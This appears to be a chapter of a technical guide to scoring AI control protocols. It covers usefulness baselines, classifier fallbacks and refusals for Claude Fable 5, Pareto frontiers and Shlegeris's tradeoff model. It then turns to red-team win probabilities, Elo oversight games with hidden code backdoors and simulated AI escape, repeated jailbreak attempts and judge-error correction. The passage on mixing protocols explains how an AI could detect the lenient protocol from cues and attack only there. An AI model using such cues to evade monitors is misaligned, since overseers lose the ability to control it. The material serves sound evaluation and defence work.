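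Other protocols redirect a flagged request to a weaker model instead of blocking it or letting it through. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers that look for dangerous requests in fields such as biology and hacking. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch the company said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a fallback, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of ordinary user sessions and the second is a share of test tasks.

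Counting fallbacks works only if they are visible. Anthropic had planned to give subtly worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. A count of blocked requests would have missed all of these. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how the company switched to a visible fallback after an outcry. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. To detect a loss of quality like the one Anthropic planned, an evaluator has to grade the answers as well as count the refusals.

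### Scoring against two baselines

A task completion rate of 70% could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the tasks are. Evaluators can put it on a common scale with two baselines:

normalised usefulness = (system − weak baseline) ÷ (strong baseline − weak baseline)

The strong baseline is what the AI achieves with no protocol. The weak baseline is what the firm could achieve without that AI, for example by using an older model it trusts. A protocol scores 100% if it matches the strong baseline and zero if it only matches the weak one.

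Suppose the firm's agent completes 70% of tasks under the protocol and 80% without it. If the older model completes 40%, the score is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 75%. If the older model completes 60%, the score is (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 50%. The agent performs the same in both cases, but its advantage over the older model is smaller in the second, so the 10-point loss under the protocol is a larger share of that advantage. If a paper reports only the normalised score, readers can't tell which of these situations it describes.

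The formula also magnifies errors. With baselines of 60% and 80%, an error of five percentage points in the measured 70% moves the score by 25 points, compared with 12.5 points if the baselines are 40% and 80%. Scores can go above 100%. If the weak baseline is zero, the ticket protocol's delivery rate of 68.4% scores about 103% against the unprotected agent's 66.7%, though the excess over 100% is almost certainly noise.

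For fallbacks the formula gives a simple result. Suppose the strong model completes 80% of tasks, the weak model completes 60%, and the classifier flags 8% of honest tasks. If the weak model takes over the flagged tasks and they are of typical difficulty, the system completes

0.92 × 80% + 0.08 × 60% = 78.4%

The normalised score is one minus the share flagged, or 92%, whatever the two baselines are. If the system refused the flagged tasks instead of using a fallback, it would complete 73.6% and score only 68%. Evaluators of Fable 5 faced the same choice. In the ordinary apps a flag led to a fallback, but most evaluators used Anthropic's programming interface, where a flag led to a refusal unless they turned fallbacks on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5's abilities alone, while others included the refusals and fallbacks. To score the protocol,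 an evaluator needs a figure that includes refusals and fallbacks, with the figure for the model's abilities alone as the strong baseline.

An average usefulness score can hide large losses in one field. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so on biology users got little more than the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests, mainly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. Professional biology research and drug development still triggered fallbacks. A biologist and a tax adviser would score the same protocol very differently, so it helps to report usefulness by type of work.

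The right weak baseline is whatever the developer would otherwise do. Anthropic argues that the alternative to releasing Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier was to hold it back for weeks or months while building a more precise one. The broad classifier lost a great deal of useful work compared with releasing the model unprotected, but it lost nothing compared with not releasing it, and users in other fields got the model sooner.

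### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Developers often publish how many attacks a safeguard stops but not how much it reduces the model's usefulness. Anthropic has published both for its constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed, which Anthropic uses to generate their training data.

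*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. With a fixed amount of computing power, the model could handle only 81% as many conversations, so the extra computing would reduce usefulness much more than the extra refusals.

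The latest published version refuses fewer queries and needs less extra compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran it for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifiers scored queries without acting on them, and would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1% if the system ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

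Most of the compute saving comes from running a large classifier on fewer exchanges. An intermediate design ran a first classifier on every exchange and a second, about three times as large, on the roughly 10% that the first flagged. If running the second classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, this design takes 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43. The latest version replaces the first classifier with a probe on the model's internal activations, which takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the intermediate design's compute, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

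The fall in refusals is harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the first figure is the increase in refusals over a sample of conversations, while the second is the share of queries refused, and a conversation can contain several queries. A version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, and compared with that figure the drop is about a third.

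They compared four designs in all. The last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
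| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Refusal rates depend on what people ask. The researchers set the single classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it refused 0.038% of queries in Anthropic's own traffic. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so the newest design may be less useful to scientists than its average refusal rate suggests.

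The 0.05% figure also does not apply to Fable 5. Anthropic made that model's safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block, much larger than in any earlier launch. At launch, it estimated fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. That estimate covers more subjects and uses a different unit, but its upper limit is a hundred times higher. Better technology now provides a given level of protection with less loss of usefulness, and Anthropic has chosen to use more protection for its more dangerous model.

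### Building the curve

An evaluator can compare protocols by plotting usefulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Each protocol at each setting is one point. In the simplest case, the firm stops every flagged run and loses the task, so usefulness is one minus the false-positive rate. A threshold of 7 gives a usefulness of 98% and a safety of 80%, and a threshold of 5 gives 91% for both. Varying the threshold traces the monitor's ROC curve, flipped left to right. The curve has a different shape when the protocol delays tasks, hands them to a weaker model or makes the agent work differently.

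Gao and colleagues provide a real example. They gave 60 malicious Skills and 60 harmless counterparts to two scanners that inspect a Skill before anyone installs it. Cisco makes one and NVIDIA makes the other, which is called SkillSpector. Each has a first stage of fixed checks and a second stage that uses a language model. Here usefulness is the share of harmless Skills admitted and safety is the share of malicious ones rejected:

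| Scanner | Usefulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, first stage only | 81.7% | 33.3% |
| Cisco, both stages | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| SkillSpector, first stage only | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| SkillSpector, both stages | 46.7% | 98.3% |

One protocol dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Cisco's full scanner dominates SkillSpector's first stage, so anyone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose SkillSpector's first stage. The other three options make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates.

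The amount of usefulness lost for each gain in safety changes along the frontier. Adding the second stage to Cisco's scanner loses one harmless Skill and stops 29 more malicious ones, a trade almost anyone would accept. Moving from there to SkillSpector's full scanner loses another 20 harmless Skills and stops only ten more malicious ones. If both kinds are equally common, this move makes sense only if a malicious Skill does more than twice as much damage as the loss of a harmless one. In real use most Skills are harmless, so the damage would have to be greater still.

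With more than two measures, fewer options dominate one another. In the classifier comparison, the latest design beats the older one on all three measures. It also uses less compute and has a lower vulnerability rate than the two-classifier design, but it refuses more queries, so neither dominates. Its advantage on vulnerabilities is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-classifier design. A second success would have doubled its rate to about ten per million and made it worse than the two-classifier design on two of the three measures.

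Curves can also cross. Suppose the firm compares two ways of handling flagged runs. One blocks them, and the other hands them to a weaker model, which preserves more honest work but may still do some harm. The firm varies the threshold and measures the safety of each at three levels of usefulness:

| Usefulness | Safety with blocking | Safety with a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 88% |
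| 70% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 40% | 70% |

If the points are joined by straight lines, the curves cross at a usefulness of about 74%. Blocking is safer below that level, and the weaker model is safer above it. Average safety between 50% and 90% usefulness is 79% for blocking and 80.5% for the weaker model, so a paper that used this average would recommend the weaker model. Between 50% and 70%, however, blocking averages 93% and the weaker model 85%. The result depends on the range, as it does with the area under an ROC curve, so a firm that knows how much useful work it is willing to lose should compare safety at that level of usefulness.

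### Mixing protocols

A firm can reach points between two protocols by choosing one of them at random for each run. Suppose a strict protocol has a usefulness of 40% and a safety of 95%, and a lenient one has 80% and 60%. If the firm uses each for half of its runs, then

- usefulness = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%
- safety = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

Suppose a third protocol has a usefulness of 60% and a safety of 75%. Neither of the original protocols dominates it, so it belongs to the frontier on a simple plot. But the even mixture is just as useful and 2.5 points safer. Mixing the strict and lenient protocols in other proportions gives every other point on the straight line between them, so the firm can disregard any protocol below that line.

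This averaging assumes that attacks are equally likely under both protocols. An AI that could tell which protocol applied would attack only under the lenient one. Safety would then fall to 60%, while the usefulness of honest work would stay at 60%. The third protocol, at 75% safety, would be much better. The AI could identify the protocol from clues as simple as a longer pause before each command, a missing tool, or a rota that uses the strict protocol on Mondays.

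The adversary doesn't need to be certain. If a share x of attempts falls under the lenient protocol, the safety of the mixture is

95% − 35% × x

This drops below 75% once x exceeds about 57%. An AI that guessed right 60% of the time, equally often for both protocols, and attacked only when it expected the more lenient protocol would make the mixture worse than the third protocol. An evaluator who reports a point on the line between two protocols should run the red team against the actual mixture, with whatever clues the AI would have in use, because averaging the results of two separate tests assumes the AI has no clues.

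### Choosing a point on the curve

The frontier rules out bad protocols, but it doesn't determine how much usefulness a developer should give up. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research models this decision in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. He assumes that a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness and will choose the measures that add the most safety for that sacrifice. Safety can then increase in two ways. Better technology moves the whole frontier outwards, so the developer gets more safety for the same loss of usefulness. A larger "safety budget", meaning a willingness to give up more usefulness, moves the developer along the frontier towards more safety.

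He gives two situations that this could describe well. In the first, a reasonable developer shares the beliefs and values of the people worried about safety but has to hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. In the second, the developer cares less about the risks but will make concessions up to a limit, for instance because valued employees threaten to quit. If those employees understand the risks and can choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that add the most safety within that limit.

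Shlegeris offers several definitions of the two axes and thinks that different ones suit different purposes:

- **Risk from acting and from not acting.** Safety is the probability that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions. Usefulness is the probability that other people cause none, which a developer might improve by staying ahead of them.
- **Speed.** Usefulness is the developer's rate of progress towards its goals, as a share of the rate it would have if it ignored the risk from its own AI. A measure might cost as much as slowing all the developer's staff and computers by 20%.
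- **Scheming and honest models.** Safety is the expected value of using the AI if it is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its developers. Usefulness is the expected value if it is not. In practice, control researchers reduce the first to the chance of a catastrophe, on the assumption that this outweighs everything else a scheming model might do.

The last definition is closest to how evaluators score protocols, measuring safety on staged attacks and usefulness on honest work. When the developer and the people worried about safety disagree, he instead defines usefulness as value as judged by the developer, and safety as value as judged by the worried people.

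Shlegeris argues that the model fails when developers act to satisfy outsiders who have other beliefs or priorities. Suppose a developer will give up ten points of usefulness. It could give up two for a monitor that adds ten points of safety and eight for a review process that adds 16. If a regulator instead requires a measure that takes all ten points and adds 15, the developer ends up with 11 points less safety. That measure might still be adopted because it is easy to explain, easy to verify or popular with some group. Better technology would not necessarily help, since the developer has little reason to adopt it unless the outsiders ask for it.

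Shlegeris gives similar examples involving uninformed employees and external risk assessors, who have to make arguments that their audience will accept. A legal limit on the total risk of an AI takeover would in theory restore efficient choices, because the developer could meet it in whatever way reduced usefulness least. He doubts that such a limit will work, because he expects the real risks to be so high that governments which believed in them would take far more drastic action, so a developer that claimed to meet the limit would probably be relying on an inaccurate risk assessment. He therefore suggests judging a proposal by both how much it would reduce usefulness and how much effort it would take to get a developer to adopt it.

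The history of Fable 5 may be an example. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, and applied export controls three days after its release. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The company says that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities and that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5. If so, the new classifier made the model somewhat less useful to ordinary programmers and added little safety. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, though, and a plot of refusals against blocked attacks would not show whether the company was right about its severity.

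Even an efficient developer may not turn better technology into more safety. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that safety improvements can lead to more dangerous use, which may offset some or all of the benefit, or even outweigh it. For example, a developer that could raise safety from 77.5% to 85% while keeping usefulness at 60% might instead keep safety at 77.5% and take the whole gain as usefulness. An evaluator who measures only the frontier would record an improvement in either case.

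A larger safety budget is arguably not always desirable. If both axes measure the risk of catastrophe, as in the first definition, the goal is to minimize their sum. Suppose a measure cuts the risk from the developer's own AI by one percentage point but raises the risk from other people by two, because it slows the developer down. Total risk goes up by about one point, so the measure does harm. A perfectly reasonable developer would stop adding safety measures when gaining one more point of safety meant losing exactly one point of usefulness. Pressing that developer to go further would increase total risk, and only better technology would reduce it.

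On this view, it makes sense to press for a larger safety budget only when a developer takes too much risk with its own AI, perhaps because it gains commercially from moving fast. It could one day make sense to press for a smaller one, if a developer kept people in charge of decisions for so long that the delay caused more risk than it prevented.

Most published results can't be added up like this, because they give usefulness as a share of tasks and safety as a share of attacks. To compare them, the firm has to put a value on each. Let V be the value of an average run's honest work, D the damage from a successful attack, and q the probability that a run contains an attempt. Then

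value per run = V × usefulness − q × D × (1 − safety)

Moving from the strict protocol (40% useful, 95% safe) to the lenient one (80% useful, 60% safe) gains 0.40 × V and loses 0.35 × q × D. If a run is worth $10 (V) and a successful attack costs $1 million (D), the lenient protocol is better as long as fewer than about one run in 87,500 contains an attempt (q). The firm can estimate the value of its work and perhaps the damage, but its choice also depends on how often the AI will attack, which neither axis of the curve measures.

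## Win probability against a red team

The firm measured its 80% catch rate on 100 attacks that its red team prepared in advance. A real adversary could try again after a failure or study the monitor before acting, and a more capable AI would probably be better at both. Evaluators can account for this by having the red team play against the overseer. The overseer's probability of winning depends heavily on the rules of the contest.

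### Defining the contest

A contest needs players, rules and a winning condition. At the imaginary firm, the monitor and the reviewers could play against a red team that controls the AI agent. The rules set what the red team can see (access), how often it may try (attempts), and how much time or computing power it may use (effort). The winning condition for the red team might be that customer records leave the firm's network before anyone stops the run.

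Each of these choices changes the result. If a flag is enough to stop an attack, the firm wins 80 of 100 contests. If a reviewer must also recognise the attack, and reviewers recognise 70% of the flagged ones, it wins 56. If the red team may test its attacks on the monitor beforehand and discard any that score 7 or more, the firm could lose nearly every contest with the same monitor and staff.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) formally defines win probability. Each contest starts from a context, such as a program the adversary will tamper with. The adversary acts, the overseer responds, and one of them wins. The win probability is the overseer's chance of winning, averaged over contexts and over the random variation in the models' outputs. Evaluators estimate it as the share of contests the overseer wins, and this estimate has the same sampling error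 as a catch rate.

### Elo ratings

With 14 overseers and 14 adversaries, there are 196 win rates to report. Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise them with one number per player. The formula for a single contest is

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

If the overseer's rating is 400 points below its opponent's, the exponent is 1, and the overseer wins with probability 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

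| Overseer's rating compared with its opponent's | Overseer's win probability |
|---|---|
| 400 higher | 90.9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 100 lower | 36.0% |
| 200 lower | 24.0% |
| 400 lower | 9.1% |
| 800 lower | 1.0% |

Each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change nothing.

The evaluator chooses the ratings that make the formula's predictions best fit the observed win rates. The formula can then predict the result of a pairing that hasn't been played. But one rating per player can't represent an overseer that is good against some opponents and bad against others. Suppose one monitor stops every data theft and no sabotage, another does the reverse, and the adversaries are a thief and a saboteur. All four players win half their contests, so they get the same rating. The formula therefore predicts a 50% win probability for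 every pairing, although the true probabilities are all 0 or 100%.

### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings to study how oversight changes as models become more capable. In each game, they gave a model one rating as overseer and another as adversary, because a model can be better at hiding something than at finding it.

| Game | What happens | The overseer wins if |
|---|---|---|
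| Mafia | One secret Mafia member removes a player each night, and each day the players discuss and vote someone out | The five villagers vote out the Mafia member before losing their majority |
| Debate | Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds | It picks the correct answer |
| Code review | The adversary hides a backdoor, a harmful hidden function, in a program | The backdoor doesn't work, or most of five separate readings detect it |
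| Wargames | An AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it | A third model, which narrates the story, rules that the AI has not escaped |

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. They expected a game rating to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once it had mastered the game. A simple counting game with a known perfect strategy showed this pattern.

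A 400-point gap in general ability need not mean a 400-point gap in a game. Suppose the overseer and adversary are evenly matched when they have the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds half a point to the adversary's game rating. An adversary with 400 more points of general ability is then 200 points ahead in the game, and the overseer wins 24% of the time, compared with 9% if the game gap were 400 points.

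In debate and wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better adversaries. In Mafia, they were better at both roles, with the larger improvement in detection. In code review, adversaries improved quickly as capability increased, while overseers barely improved.

In the code review experiment, more capable adversaries won more often because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no harder to detect than one from a weak model. Suppose a weak adversary produces a working backdoor for 40% of programs and a strong one for 90%, and the overseer detects half of each. The overseer wins 80% of contests against the weak adversary and 55% against the strong one, even though its catch rate on working backdoors is the same. The win probability is the better guide to total risk, but the firm would need the catch rate to know whether its monitor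 was detecting a smaller share of working backdoors as adversaries became more capable.

The winning condition in code review also leaves out false alarms, so an overseer could win every game by calling every program suspicious.

### Multiplying over nested steps

When the gap between overseer and adversary is large, developers might cross it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so if the steps are independent,

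P(all n steps succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the overseer's win probability at the first step, and so on. Ten steps with a 95% chance each succeed together only about 60% of the time.

More steps make each contest easier but add more chances to fail. Suppose the general gap is 600 points, game ratings rise one for one with general ability, and an overseer has a 300-point advantage in the game over an adversary of equal general ability:

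| Steps | General gap at each step | Win probability at each step | Probability that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 300 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 200 | 64% | 26% |
| 4 | 150 | 70% | 24% |
| 10 | 60 | 80% | 11% |

Three steps are best here. Without the overseer's advantage, splitting the gap would only lower the overseer's chance of winning. With a 400-point gap, that chance would be 9.1% in one step and 5.8% in two.

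Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines for their four games to find the best number of steps at a general gap of 400 points. They estimated the chances of success at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for code review and 9.4% for wargames.

Debate has the highest win rate mostly because of its rules. A judge that guesses at random is right half the time, so Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing. Random players almost never win the other three games, so the four percentages are not a valid basis for ranking the protocols.

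All four estimates also go beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no pair in the experiments was 400 points apart. In code review, the strongest adversaries won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers. The 10.0% estimate assumes that the fitted lines stay straight rather than levelling off. The researchers also played only single-step games and calculated the multi-step results from them. They note that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors compound or partly cancel out.

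The games are also simplified. The adversaries were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and an AI that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and the debaters could not secretly cooperate against the judge.

The experiments ran mostly between February and April 2025, on models several generations older than the best ones in October 2026. No one appears to have repeated the four games on newer models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how different risks change as models grow, and cites only this study for the finding that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap widens. The nearest independent result comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), which found that the gap in benchmark scores between an attacking model and its target predicts how often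 jailbreaks succeed. This supports a general relationship between capability gaps and success rates, but not the four percentages.

Engels and colleagues extend the multiplication to oversight that has to succeed repeatedly, where a high win probability in each contest can still leave a poor chance of winning them all. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, each has a 90% chance of staying under control, and one failure is permanent. The chance that the developer still has control falls below half after seven releases, or three and a half years.

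### Repeated attempts

The same arithmetic applies when an attacker can retry. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A monitor that catches 90% of attacks leaves the attacker a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

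The 65% figure applies if the firm does nothing when the monitor catches an attack. If the firm shuts the agent down after the first catch, the attacker has to succeed on its first attempt, so its chance stays at 10%. If the firm waits for a third catch, the chance is 27%. If the firm raises the catch rate to 95% but still lets the attacker retry freely, the attacker has a 40% chance over ten attempts. In this example, the firm gains more by shutting the agent down after the first catch than by halving the monitor's miss rate.

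Attempts may not be independent. If the attacker repeats the same action and the monitor always gives it the same score, ten attempts are no better than one. An attacker that learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, therefore counts an adaptive attack with several steps as one trial with a fixed budget.

Goals also differ in difficulty, so an average success rate isn't enough to predict success over many attempts. Suppose an attacker's average success rate on one attempt is 10% against each of two systems. In the first, every goal has a 10% chance of success per attempt, so after ten attempts at each goal the attacker has achieved about 65% of them. In the second, the attacker always succeeds at a tenth of the goals and never at the rest, so it achieves 10% of them however often it tries.

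Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this spread from a small number of attempts on each goal. They assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If an evaluator has measured the rate at n attempts, the estimate for a larger number N is

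rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted distribution and is small when many goals are very hard to achieve. If attackers achieve 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that they will achieve about 84% within 1,000 attempts. If every goal were equally hard, they would achieve more than 99.9%.

In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method. They also found that the ranking of attack methods after a single attempt may change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, one method was behind another after one attempt but ahead by the fifteenth.

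A red team's success rate also depends on how evaluators combine its attempts. Suppose a red team tries one goal ten times and succeeds nine times, then tries a second goal 90 times and also succeeds nine times. Pooling all attempts gives 18 successes in 100, or 18%. Averaging the two goals' rates gives 50%. *Cortex* reports both kinds of rate because they can differ when some goals get more attempts than others.

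To estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, *Cortex* uses every possible group of k recorded attempts. With n attempts and c successes, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of 20 attempts succeeded, the estimate for ten attempts is 76%. Putting the observed 10% into the earlier formula gives only 65%, because that shortcut is too low on average when it uses a rate estimated from a small sample.

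*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliable an attack is, so it counts a goal as achieved only if all k attempts succeed. Under this rule, an attack that works 90% of the time would score about 35% over ten attempts. It would score almost 100% if one success were enough, which is the rule a firm needs if it is worried about a single leak.

### Comparing attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of red-team goals that count as achieved. If the overseer wins whenever the red team fails, its win rate is one minus the attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that published rates often can't support the comparisons drawn from them. They say the rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each must measure its own quantity accurately.

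Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a 2023 study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack method and 31% for an established one. The new method needed control only of the model's sampling settings, which determine how random its replies are. It collected 392 replies to each request, and software picked the most promising one for judging. The established method used 500 steps of computation to prepare each request but got a single reply. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with a rival's three-year rate. They suggest giving the established method 392 chances too, using prompts from different steps of its preparation.

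They also tested how well repetition alone works. An earlier comparison of attacks had reported a 31% success rate for unmodified requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, with one reply to each. When they collected 50 replies to each request with very random sampling, the rate was 83%, compared with 88% for the best attack in the earlier study. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference isn't reliable, but any attack that gets 50 attempts should have to beat 50 plain repetitions.

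The randomness itself had little effect on the average success rate for one reply, except at the highest settings. It mainly spread the risk over more requests. Some requests that had almost always failed now had a small chance of success, and repeating them many times could make success likely.

A fixed limit on attempts can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on the model Vicuna. When the first method got a single reply per goal and the second got up to 25, the second was ahead by 32 percentage points. When both got at most five, the second was behind by 50 points. The researchers had also cut the second method's parallel searches from five to one, so they can't say how much of the reversal came from the number of replies.

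Flawed goals can make a system look unsafe when it is only being useful. In the same comparison of attacks, the "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break the policy being tested in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A safeguard that blocked all ten would lower the attack success rate, but some of that improvement would be a loss of usefulness.

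### Correcting for judge error

In large tests, an automated judge, separate from the monitor under test, usually decides whether each attack succeeded. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack method, which took four replies per request, on 50 requests and three models. A judge that counted an attack as successful if it found no refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that graded whether the reply was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely restated the request.

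The language model may still be wrong in some cases. A third judge, a trained classifier, scored this attack at 62.7% but scored another at zero, which the language model had scored at 37.3%. No judge was consistently stricter than the others, and without independent labels the researchers couldn't calculate any judge's error rates.

A judge's errors matter even when it is equally accurate on two systems. Let a be the true attack success rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

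measured rate = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it measures 60% for one and 46% for the other. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

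The judge misses more of the red team's successes on system A and counts more failed attempts as successes on system B. A reader would conclude that A is safer, although the two are equally safe.

If the judge's error rates are known, the evaluator can work back to the true rate. Multiplying out the equation gives

measured rate = FPR + a × (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting the FPR from both sides and dividing by the difference gives

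a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this is (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16), or 50%. For system B, it is (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), also 50%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The error rates usually have to come from a human-labelled sample, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes. The correction also requires the judge to be better than guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes as TPR > FPR.

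In practice, a judge needs to be more than slightly better than guessing, because the correction divides by its TPR minus its FPR. If the TPR is 60% and the FPR is 40%, the correction divides by 0.2, so an error of two percentage points in the measured rate becomes an error of ten in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the difference between TPR and FPR is small.

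A good judge can also be too inaccurate when successful attacks are rare. Suppose the measured attack success rate is 5%, the judge's TPR is 90%, and it wrongly counted four of 100 failed attacks as successes. The corrected rate is about 1.2%. But with only 100 failed attacks, the 95% interval for the judge's FPR runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. That range includes 5%, so all of the measured successes could be the judge's mistakes.

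*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also points out that using one set of labels for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook an unusual but safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In that study, changing the judge also reversed the order of two other Claude models, whose success rates were 24% and 40% under one judge and 64% and 36% under the other. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately on each system and each attack method.

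Repeated attempts increase the chance of a false positive from the judge as well as the chance of a real success. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as harmful and its errors are independent, it would find at least one "success" among 392 harmless replies 98% of the time. A perfectly safe model would then appear to fail on almost every goal. To correct for this, the evaluator has to measure how often the whole procedure, including the selection of the best reply, reports a success when there was none. An error rate measured on single replies is not enough.

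Nguyen and colleagues' results may include errors of this kind. When they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 unchanged and took one reply to each, none of their judges counted a success. With 100 replies to each request, the refusal-phrase judge counted all 50 requests as successes and the language-model judge counted half. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. The researchers take this as a warning that a model that refuses once may comply later, which could well be true. But if the language-model judge assessed each reply independently, a false-positive rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce its 50% result even if no reply was harmful.

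### The agent score difference

Win probability measures how often the overseer reaches the right result against an adversary trying to deceive it. A developer might also want to know whether a protocol gives an AI a reason to be honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes the agent score difference for this, which compares how well the AI does under the protocol when it argues for the truth and when it argues for a falsehood.

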